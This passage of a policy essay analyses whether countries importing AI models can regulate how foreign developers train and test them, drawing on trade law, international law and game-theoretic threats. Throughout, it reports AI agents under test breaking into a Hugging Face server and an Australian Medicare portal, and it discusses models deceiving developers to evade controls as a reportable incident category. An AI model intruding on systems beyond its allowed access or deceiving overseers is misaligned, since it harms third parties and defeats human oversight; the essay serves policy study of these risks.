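|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | No |

Neither law defines "extensively", and each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Regulators receive summaries instead of test data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for them to check what a company tells them. Developers also have little guidance on what exactly to disclose, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

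The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that it covered even the Hugging Face breach. The two laws, and a similar one in Illinois, list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The other requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models may have met the first two conditions, but a breach that injured nobody and did limited financial damage probably did not meet the last. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal did less damage and would have been even harder to fit under the definition.

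A country that bears only part of the harm can be expected to have weak rules, because its government has little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect foreigners. The state laws partly fit this pattern. They mostly require paperwork, which is cheap, and let companies decide how much precaution to take. California may pass incident reports to its own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but Kwon and Casper's list includes no foreign governments. However, the laws did not require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face either, so indifference to foreigners cannot be the whole explanation. California also has about half a per cent of the world's people and a large part of the AI industry, so it would probably not have legislated at all if it cared only about its own share of the harm.

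Companies can go further than the law requires, as Anthropic did in November 2026. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to a passage of CEO Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and weight security than it could yet provide. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

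A foreign government would want better security and alignment before training, and Anthropic chose both without a law requiring them. These measures had a competitive downside. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is about 12 to 23 per cent of that lead over China.

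Amodei also describes how a practice like this can spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, process standards can spread through the market for staff even when they do not spread through the market for goods, because a company's engineers can see how it guards its weights and its customers cannot. This evidence deserves some caution because it is Amodei's account of his own company's influence.

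A foreign government cannot rely on a voluntary delay, because the company can end it at any time and outsiders cannot easily check it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages as usual, though another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas, which suggests he doubts that voluntary restraint is enough.

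American self-interest probably protects foreigners best against theft of model weights, which would deprive the United States of a strategic advantage, and against catastrophes so large that the harm to Americans alone would justify strict rules. It does much less to prevent smaller harms, such as a modest breach of a foreign server. An importing country therefore has the clearest interest of its own in preventing these smaller harms, for which the evidence is also strongest.

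### Uncertain catastrophes

The gravest harms have not happened, and some people think they never will. An importing country can still have an interest in preventing them if the expected benefit of a rule exceeds its cost:

*Δp* × *H* > *C*

Here *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do to the country, *Δp* is how much the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe, and *C* is what the country gives up under the rule. Even if catastrophe is likely, a rule that doesn't lower its probability is worth nothing.

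Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country $500 billion, and a rule would cost it $100 million, mainly by delaying access to new models. The rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. Two people who agree on the facts of 2026 might still put that probability at 6 per cent and 0.16 per cent. If the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, the first person would value it at $3 billion and the second at $80 million, so they would disagree about whether to adopt it even though both calculated correctly.

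Sceptics can reply that both probabilities are guesses, and that almost any rule looks worthwhile once someone multiplies a guess by a large enough loss. They can also doubt that the rule would lower the risk, since slowing careful developers could put careless ones in the lead or delay models that would help defend networks. Similarly, Amodei opposes halting development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Bown and McCulloch report in *Environmental Issues*, a survey of trade law and economics, that some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) fear that others will use precaution to justify trade barriers they could not otherwise defend.

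These replies are more convincing against some rules than others. A long pause in training could plausibly help a less careful rival, but a duty to monitor test runs, or to warn the owner of a damaged server within days, seems unlikely to. Cheap rules also require less agreement about probabilities. If a rule achieved the same reduction in risk for $10 million, both people in the example would support it. The breaches of 2026 are enough to justify a rule about warning victims, even without a forecast of catastrophe.

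### Countries that gain from AI

An importing country might also accept the risk because it gains so much from AI. Amodei expects large benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. A poor country with few doctors and few computerised public services could gain much from cheap, capable models and lose little in a breach. It might well want foreign developers to hurry, and might see Anthropic's six-week delay as a setback.

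Bown and McCulloch explain that the best level of pollution for society is not zero unless getting rid of it costs nothing. Stewart argued that this level differs from country to country. Developing countries have long complained that richer ones use trade rules to impose their environmental preferences, which critics call "eco-imperialism". A rich importing country that demanded very strict AI rules could face the same complaint.

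Still, a country can welcome foreign companies' AI development and object to a risk those companies could easily avoid. Airline passengers accept some danger to travel, but they expect the airline to maintain its engines. The third premise therefore has to hold for each precaution separately, and it holds more easily when the precaution is to monitor tests than when it is to stop them.

Using a foreign model also does not show that a country has accepted the risks of making it. A government can weigh a product's benefits against its dangers when it decides whether to allow it, but it has no such choice about production. A country that used no American AI would have faced the same risk to its servers. The government may not even know about the risk. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, notes that OpenAI itself took 54 days to discover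 that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

### The duty not to harm other countries

Where an importing country has an interest in how AI is developed abroad, the law determines what the country may do about it. For example, a developer in California might be testing an unreleased model on an ordinary research task when the model breaks into an Australian government server and wipes it. The agent in the Medicare incident reached its target in much the same way, but did nothing so destructive.

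The classic precedent concerns a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal found Canada responsible and ordered that the smelter stop causing fume damage in Washington. Making the metal caused the harm, regardless of the metal's properties or who bought it, so international law has long recognised a duty that covers how goods are produced.

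The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, set out the duty in more detail in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under the articles, a country that hosts a dangerous activity must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other countries or at least minimise the risk. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and it must have a measurable effect on something like health, property or industry. A low probability of disaster counts as a significant risk, but a very low probability of lesser harm does not.

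The standard is due diligence, which a government meets by taking the care expected of a good government, even if harm follows. More dangerous activities require more care, and the government has to keep up with changes in technology. It should require operators to get permission in advance, and should assess possible harm abroad before granting it.

A government cannot defend itself by arguing that its own law required nothing more. The International Law Commission cites the arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed other countries only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that a neutral country must amend its laws when they are insufficient.

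In the case of the wiped server, Australia could argue that the damage was significant and that the United States had failed to take due care. The United States could cite SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Australia could reply that these laws require developers to describe how they manage the risk of internal use without setting a minimum level of security for tests. Much would depend on timing, because a country is not responsible for consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen. The United States might have been able to use that defence in June 2026, but it would be much harder to use after the Hugging Face breach, so a second incident like the first would give Australia a stronger claim.

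The articles are hard to apply to software, however, because they cover only harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity. This limit excludes the effects of monetary policy. In the commission's example, a weapons stockpile falls under the articles because it might explode, not because someone might use the weapons in a war. An agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative resembles the explosion, if deleting files counts as a physical consequence. A criminal who attacks a hospital with stolen model weights is more like someone using the weapons in a war. Racing pressure between developers looks more like economic policy and probably falls outside the articles. The duty may therefore be easiest to apply to misaligned agents, even if theft or racing does more damage.

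The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who oversaw the commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The underlying duty has firmer support, since the International Court of Justice has recognised it as part of international law, at least for environmental harm.

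Even if the duty applied in full, it would bind the government of the producing country and would not let Australia regulate the developer. Australia could demand that the United States regulate its developers properly. The articles entitle countries at risk to take part in managing the risk, but do not give them a veto. Where two countries claim jurisdiction over an activity, the one where it takes place generally prevails.

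### Jurisdiction based on effects

Under another principle, a country may apply its own law to conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. In the simplest case, which few people would dispute, someone who fires across a border and kills a person on the other side can face trial in the victim's country. Courts have taken the principle much further in competition law. In 1945 an American appeals court held that United States law could cover agreements that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, if the agreements were intended to affect American imports and did affect them. Other governments resented such claims, but European courts later accepted a version of the principle.

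The wiped server fits the simple case quite well, because the damage is direct and happens in Australia. Australia would have good grounds for applying its own law to the developer. Criminal law might not help much, since hacking offences usually require intent and the developer never meant its model to attack anyone. A civil claim or a fine for negligence would work better.

An Australian rule about how Californian developers must isolate their tests would be harder to justify. Before the model broke in, the test had no more connection to Australia than to Brazil or Japan. The rule would rest on a possible effect, and the case for effects jurisdiction is weaker when no effect has occurred yet and nobody can say where one will.

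A country's right to make a rule also does not give it the power to enforce that rule abroad. Australian inspectors cannot enter a data centre in California without American permission. Liability can partly substitute for inspection, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But the International Law Commission prefers prevention because money often cannot restore what people have lost, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

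### Shrimp, turtles and the link to the regulator

Trade law addresses the narrower question of when a country may restrict imports because of how foreigners produce them. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to use nets that let sea turtles escape. As with the tuna, the shrimp looked the same whichever nets were used. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

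When the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the case in 1998, it declined to decide whether trade law lets a country protect only resources within its own borders. It found a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States because the turtles migrate through American waters as well as foreign ones. The United States still lost. Bown and McCulloch explain that the Appellate Body objected to how the United States had run the scheme, which treated the four countries far more harshly than some others. The ban did not fail because it concerned a method of production. The United States then opened negotiations on protecting turtles and offered money, training and technical help with the nets. It won a final appeal in 2001 with the import restriction still in place.

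Australia's link to the wiped server is closer than America's link to the turtles, because the harm happened on Australian soil. By analogy, Australia might be allowed to make access to its market depend on how a developer isolates its tests. But the ruling relied on a treaty exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which would not cover a server. A model that customers use over the internet is also more likely to count as a service than a good. According to Bown and McCulloch, WTO rules on services have exceptions similar to the ones for protecting life and health in the rules on goods. These would cover a wiped hospital system more easily than a wiped statistics portal. Bown and McCulloch regarded the general question of standards based on production methods as unresolved even after the turtle case.

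### If every country could regulate every developer

One objection is that if exposure to a global harm entitles a country to regulate its source, almost 200 governments could each regulate every frontier developer. Their rules would sometimes conflict, and some would be dangerous. For example, a government that insisted on inspecting how a developer guards its weights would learn a lot about how to steal them, and governments are among those most likely to try.

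The objection is much weaker against the duty not to harm other countries, because every exposed country can ask the American government to take due care, and one good set of American rules could satisfy them all. The problem arises when each country writes its own rules, whether it bases them on effects or on control of its market, so claims on either basis need limits.

One possible limit is to allow claims only for serious harm. That would rule out claims over unwanted edits to a wiki, and perhaps over the Medicare breach, if the people who doubted its importance are right. But it would do little to reduce the number of countries with a claim, because the most serious harms could reach everybody.

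Requiring a real link between the regulating country and the harm would exclude more countries. Damage that has already happened on a country's territory is a clear link, so Australia would have a claim over the wiped server but Brazil would not. For a possible global catastrophe, though, every country's link is about equally strong. Stewart's condition for trade restrictions over global harms is that a substantial number of countries adopt them, which would help here by replacing many separate sets of rules with a few common ones.

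A country could also be required to hold its own firms to the same rules. This would help restrain a government that wants to protect its AI industry, since strict rules would hurt its own companies too. It would do little to restrain a country with no frontier developers, which could impose very costly rules on foreign companies alone. Such a country should at least have to treat all foreign developers alike, requiring the same precautions of a Chinese company as of an American one. The United States failed to give shrimp exporters from different countries this equal treatment.

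## Why refusing the product does not remove the harm

An importing country can usually stop a foreign developer from selling to its citizens, and that is often enough to protect them from a dangerous product. If it bans cars with dirty exhausts, its air gets cleaner as the cars leave its roads, whatever foreign carmakers do next. But banning a model because its developer guards the weights badly does not prevent a thief from stealing the weights and using them against the country's hospitals. The ban also denies the country's people the use of the model.

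### Bans that protect and bans that threaten

In McAusland's equations, pollution from car exhausts depends on how many cars a country uses, so a ban can reduce it to zero. Pollution from factory chimneys depends on how many goods the factories make, so a ban in another country reduces it only if the factories make fewer.

Suppose an importing country gains 40 from using a model and loses 60 from the harm the model does. The effect of a ban depends on where the harm comes from.

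| Source of the harm | Model allowed | Model banned | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model at home | 40 − 60 = −20 | 0 | Gain of 20 |
| Development of the model abroad | 40 − 60 = −20 | −60 | Loss of 40 |

Banning a model that is dangerous to use protects the importing country directly. When the harm comes from how the developer works, a ban helps only as a threat that gets the developer to change its methods, preferably before the country has to impose it.

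Many harms come from both development and use, because a carelessly trained model may also misbehave when customers use it. A ban leaves the country better off whenever use alone causes more than 40 of harm. If use caused 45 of the 60, for example, the country would gain 5 even if the developer changed nothing.

A ban can also increase a country's exposure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. If a country's defenders were using the banned model to find flaws in their own software, losing it could raise the harm above 60. The government could exempt them, but each exemption preserves some of the developer's sales and weakens the threat.

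### What the producing side stands to lose

In the earlier example, where a quarter of the harm falls in the producing country, full precaution would cost that country a net 28.125. Closing a market can therefore force the country to take full precaution only if access to that market is worth more than 28.125 to it.

An importing country with a less valuable market can still obtain some additional precaution, because small increases cost the producing country little. Raising precaution from 2.5 to *x* costs the producing country (*x* − 2.5)²/2, so an importing country whose market is worth *M* to it can obtain at most *x* = 2.5 + √(2*M*).

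| Value of market access, *M* | Most precaution a threat can obtain | Harm left abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 56.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 41.25 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 26.25 |
| 18 | 8.5 | 11.25 |
| 28.125 | 10 | 0 |

A market worth 2 is only 7 per cent as valuable as one worth 28.125, but an importer could use it to remove more than a quarter of the harm abroad. An importer with modest influence does better asking for monitoring of test runs than for the strictest possible security.

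These figures apply when the developer and its government act as a single decision-maker. A company deciding alone would pay the full 46.875 cost of the extra precaution, while most of the 18.75 of harm avoided at home would benefit other people. If the market were worth 35, the government would have reason to order the change, but the company would not make it voluntarily.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

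Once a developer has refused to change its methods, the importer would lose 40 and gain nothing by carrying out the ban. A developer that works this out can ignore the threat, expecting the importer to back down.

Economists who study climate agreements have run into the same problem. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with countries that stay out. In some versions the embargo was unnecessary or ineffective, and in others it made things worse. Sometimes the threat would have held the agreement together, but the members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments between members sometimes solved this, presumably because a country that loses a lot from an embargo needs compensation before others will believe it would take part.

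Threatening a smaller penalty can be more believable. Irfanoglu and Sesmero (2011) distinguish between a credible sanction, which the threatening country would carry out, and an effective one, which is severe enough to change the other side's behaviour. They simulated a case in which China alone refused to tax emissions from farming and forestry. Tariffs were credible only below 9 per cent, and effective only above a minimum that varied. A total ban on a leading model is more like a very high tariff. Barring the developer from government contracts might cost the importer 4 instead of 40, so the developer would have more reason to believe the threat, but would also lose less if it were carried out.

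Passing a law in advance helps too. If the law automatically bars companies that fail a condition from the market, a minister can spare one only by changing the law or publicly granting an exemption. Australia's planned duties for frontier AI companies, described in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, could work this way if the final law leaves little discretion.

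Even a country that can commit itself has to ask whether the threat is a good bet. If success is worth *G* and failure costs 40, the threat is worth making when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* > 40/(40 + *G*).

If one importer bore all the harm abroad, *G* would be 56.25 and the threat would need a 42 per cent chance of working. If 25 countries shared the harm equally, *G* would be 2.25 for each, and a threat by one country acting alone would need about a 95 per cent chance of working.

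Threatening a ban is easier to justify when countries deal with a developer repeatedly. Suppose these are yearly amounts, a failed ban lasts one year, and a successful threat keeps the developer careful for ten. Success is then worth 22.5 to each of the 25 countries, and the threshold falls to 64 per cent. An importer that deals with several developers also has a reason to carry out one ban at a loss, so that the other developers believe its next threat.

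If the 25 countries act jointly, each still stands to gain 2.25 a year or lose 40. But the developer now risks losing 25 markets, so the threat is much more likely to work. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that an AI company could dismiss one middle power's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a whole bloc. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would make access to the world's largest markets depend on verifiable safety standards, so that companies could not profit without meeting them.

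### When lost sales slow development

Banning a product because of how it is made could directly protect the importing country if the lost sales reduced production. When steel orders fall, producers make less steel and emit less smoke. But a single AI training run serves every customer, so a developer that loses the Australian market still needs the same run to serve everyone else.

Losing a large market could still leave a developer with less to spend on its next model. If a ban shrinks the harmful activity by a fraction *r*, it removes 60*r* of harm, which exceeds the 40 the importer gives up only if *r* is more than two thirds. Few if any importers buy enough to have that effect. Sales will matter even less if developers come to earn more from using their models for research than from serving customers, as Thiergart and colleagues expect. A developer could also use the chips that had served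 the lost customers for training, and might spend less on security if it is short of money.

### Developers outside the market's reach

A developer that sells nothing in a country loses nothing when that country closes its market, so in the table above, *M* is zero and precaution stays at 2.5.

A developer may have many customers for its other products even if nobody outside the company uses its internal models. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, but it had ChatGPT users all over the world. An importing country could make ChatGPT's access to its market depend on how OpenAI tests all its models. The condition would have to cover the company's conduct and not only the models it sells, a distinction that also matters under the European Union's AI Act. A company funded by investors, or by profits from its own research, could still escape such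 a condition.

Even when a country bans an AI product to protect its own residents, they can get around the ban if the model's weights have been published. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an essay from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The essay suggests placing obligations on the platforms that distribute weights, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. That would probably stop many ordinary users and businesses, but criminals could look for copies elsewhere. The rule also would not affect how the developer had trained the model or secured an unreleased version of it.

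### Free riding among importers

If one country's threat leads a developer to work more safely, every other country benefits without taking any risk. Each importer would therefore prefer that another country make the threat.

Suppose each of the 25 importers has a market worth 2 to the producing country. Fourteen markets are worth 28, just short of the 28.125 needed for full precaution, and fifteen are worth 30. A coalition of fourteen that insists on full precaution will therefore fail, and each member will either lose 40 or back down. A coalition of fifteen will succeed without anyone having to ban anything, so its members give up little. A sixteenth country has no need to join and might attract developers by promising never to ban them. If too many countries stay out for this reason, the coalition won't reach fifteen members.

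*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studied this kind of tipping point in theory and in the laboratory. Players in the experiment could make free trade conditional on contributing to a global public good, such as a stable climate, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. In one version, a single vote could link trade to contributions for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point.

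Groups that needed a large majority tried the link less often than groups in the single-vote version, but they were more likely to get everyone to cooperate when they tried it, and they ended up better off overall. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar design in the Montreal Protocol, which combined trade bans with a minimum number of members.

AI importers could copy this by agreeing on a condition that takes effect only once fifteen of them have adopted it. No country would then risk 40 by joining a coalition too small to succeed. The comparison with the experiment is loose because every player in it had a contribution to make, whereas most AI importers have no frontier developers to restrain.

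### Retaliation

The producing country can answer with threats of its own. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that taxed the digital services of American technology companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The European Union did not back down. On 24 July, he announced an investigation of the Union's trade practices over its fines on American technology companies, accusing it of "robbing" them (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Some US Republicans have also called for retaliation against Australia over a law that imposes charges on technology giants (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

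The July announcement came a day after the European Commission fined Google 890 million euros for breaking competition rules for large digital platforms. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant, warned in an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the damage could fall on European exporters with little connection to technology (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*). An importing government would then face opposition from its own winemakers or carmakers, who have no particular stake in how Californian companies test their models.

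None of these disputes was about AI safety, and Americans who want stricter rules at home might welcome some foreign pressure. But an importer still has to account for retaliation. Suppose retaliation means a loss of 20 whether or not the threat works. The importer that bears all the harm abroad then needs a 62 per cent chance of success to justify the threat, up from 42.

William Nordhaus, an economist who proposed a "climate club" with tariffs on outsiders, assumed that countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise lacks credibility, because a country holds back from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to respond in kind. When they allow for retaliation, they find no case in which every country does best by cooperating regardless of what the others do. At best, countries want to join if enough others join, and at worst each prefers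 to stay out whatever the others do.

The producing country can also withhold the models. According to CEPS, the American government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and a more restricted model, Fable 5, offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release, because of a claimed way around its safeguards. The order was not retaliation, but it showed that the government could abruptly cut off foreign users. A government prepared to withhold a model is less likely to be swayed by another country's threat to refuse it.

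### What an importer cannot see

A developer could promise better security, keep its access to the market and change very little. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that software, unlike hardware, is easy to alter or hide quickly, which makes violations hard to detect even during on-site inspections.

Suppose an importer detects only one in four broken promises by a developer. Breaking the promise saves the producing side 28.125, but it loses the market if caught. It does better by keeping the promise only if the market is worth more than 112.5, four times the threshold with perfect detection.

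Information from inside the company would help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that whistleblowers could tell inspectors where to look, and that inspectors could compare a company's declared projects with its financial records. Importers could also choose conditions that are easier to check. For example, a company would find it hard to hide indefinitely that it had broken a duty to warn victims within days, because a victim, a journalist or a former employee may later reveal the incident and the lack of warning. A duty to guard model weights is harder to check, because outsiders may never learn that the weights were poorly guarded unless someone steals them.

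### The least careful developer

Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of an accident that seriously harms people abroad, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 9.6 per cent. If pressure from importers lowers the risk at four of the developers to 0.2 per cent each and the fifth ignores it, that chance falls to 2.8 per cent. The pressure has removed most of the risk, although most of what remains comes from the fifth developer.

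Theft works differently because thieves choose their targets. If the five models are about equally capable, someone who wants any one of them will go after the one with the weakest security. Better security at the other four does little to stop the thief from getting such a model. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, since the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. The problem is less severe when the careful developers also have the best models, because the easiest model to steal is then less dangerous.

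Holding back a model with hazardous capabilities has a similar weakness. As CEPS points out, it works only until someone else releases an equally capable one.

Market pressure is poorly suited to weakest-link harms, which depend on the least careful developer. It works best on companies that have large sales and reputations to protect in rich countries. The least careful developer may give its model weights away or rely on government funding, so losing a market would hardly affect it.

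### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that addresses several of these difficulties. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, instead of companies, for adopting and enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

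Trager and colleagues sketch largely process standards. Governments would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use, and would review the plans for a model before the developer built it. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its systems were secure.

This would make the threat far stronger than a ban on chatbots would. A country with lax rules could lose exports of any goods made with its AI, perhaps including cars and medicines. Licensing would also cover models that a developer never sells, because regulators would be involved from the start of training.

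The import ban would be hard to apply, however, for the same reason that members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs. A car looks the same whichever AI model helped design it. Customs officers could turn away everything from an uncertified country, but they could not easily tell whether a carmaker in a certified country had used model weights downloaded from an uncertified one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls would have to evolve.

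Trager and colleagues have a stronger answer to free riding. A country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get its certificate, so a member that kept buying from uncertified countries could lose access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would be the default, and countries that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that if a few large markets left, their exit could lead others to leave in turn.

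The proposal also deals with part of the visibility problem. Each government would inspect its own companies and the international body would audit the governments, so foreign officials would have little chance to learn a developer's secrets or how to steal its weights. But importers would have to trust an audit of the American regulator without inspecting the American laboratories themselves. A government that wanted its companies to move fast could pass suitable laws and enforce them weakly. Trager and colleagues would have auditors assess both a country's rules and its ability to enforce them reliably, which would make this harder but not impossible.

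Retaliation remains a serious obstacle. If the United States and China both stayed out, members would have to give up nearly all frontier models and many goods made with them. They could not put much pressure on the United States by withholding chips, since American companies design most of the best ones. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and expand later, but a small group that included neither the United States nor China would have little leverage.

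The system would also leave out some of the weakest links. It covers only civilian AI, not models built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues chose this limit partly because private companies lead the field and arms control is slow. But a thief could still steal model weights from a careless military laboratory.

The precedents from aviation and shipping are less encouraging than they look. Airlines and shipowners have little reason to doubt a country's threat to turn away unsafe planes or ships, because doing so makes that country safer at once. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country supervises them badly. Trager and colleagues take this as a model, but the bar also keeps unsafe planes out of American skies. A port that turns away a substandard oil tanker also protects its own coast, which Barrett and Dannenberg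 give as one reason for the success of the treaty on oil pollution from ships.

Money laundering is a closer match, because lax rules in one country also hurt others. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets anti-laundering standards, assesses countries and publicly lists those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that it is hard to measure how much laundering this prevented.

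## How Australia and the European Union responded in 2026

Australia and the European Union both rely heavily on American AI models, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents interfered with computers in both places while being trained or tested in the United States. The two governments' responses are therefore a good place to look for evidence that harm from foreign production gives importers a reason to regulate it. Both began asking how American companies train and test their models, but both had already planned to regulate AI, so it is hard to tell how much the incidents mattered.

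### Australia's plans before it knew of the breach

Australia decided to legislate before anyone in its government knew about the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a new Office of AI in his department would draft them and that he expected a bill in early 2027. The breach had happened four weeks earlier, but OpenAI had not yet found it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems.

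The July plan mostly concerned data centres. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes rules that would require operators of large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they use and to meet energy and water efficiency targets. Academics writing for the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, saw the plan as a choice of softer standards over hard regulation such as mandatory guardrails. Albanese did warn in the speech against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". That worry is about depending on foreign companies, and a country could have it even if those companies' models never misbehaved.

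In September, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet proposed rules on model safety in a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C 2026). Besides data centres, the paper covered conditions for AI training, including a duty to report incidents, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely 2026). In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the reporter cmwlsn (2026) was pleasantly surprised, because experts had been calling for safety rules on frontier models and the government had barely mentioned them.

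That article is dated 18 September. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in the Medicare portal only three days earlier, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until about the 19th, so the breach is very unlikely to have influenced the paper. The Hugging Face and German wiki incidents were already public and may have influenced it.

The September conditions also seem to have been narrower than the later plan. The paper sought views on AI training and large data centres in Australia, which the government hoped to attract. A safety condition on training in Australia is an ordinary process standard, like an emissions limit on a country's own steel mills, and would not affect a test run in California.

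### The rapid review and the November announcement

The Australian government commissioned a "rapid review" after learning of the breach. The prime minister's department ran it with the Office of AI, Services Australia and the country's cyber security and AI safety agencies. On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and announced a new AI safety regulator. The underlying findings remain secret for what Albanese said were national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

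Accepting the recommendations commits the government to less than it may seem, because several only ask it to think about something. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of them:

- **Recommendation 3** asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.
- **Recommendation 4** asks it to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses. One option is to protect companies that come forward, much as existing rules restrict what officials may do with information from the victim of a cyberattack.
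- **Recommendation 8** asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both.

Albanese went further on reporting than the review did. He said the planned law would make notification mandatory and that the regulator could impose significant penalties. He promised only to pursue the options on criminal law. Information Age reported on 1 December that the government still planned to introduce the bill in 2027. The government had not published a draft of the safety duties.

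The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Without a draft text, how far each of the six duties would apply to AI production is a matter of interpretation.

| Planned duty | What it would govern | What Australia could observe from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment | Production and use | Very little without access to the company |
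| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Production and use | What the company publishes |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents, including misaligned behaviour | Disclosure | A missed report, if someone else discovers the incident |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Mainly the product | How the model behaves in tests |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Disclosure | Whether the company has one, and what it promises |
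| Respond to updated standards as technology changes | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |

The duty to maintain security controls is fully a process standard. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as building security into every stage of making a model. If the bill keeps that wording, a company that trains in California would have to meet Australian requirements there to do business in Australia. According to the classic argument, an importing country has neither the reason nor the means to impose this kind of rule.

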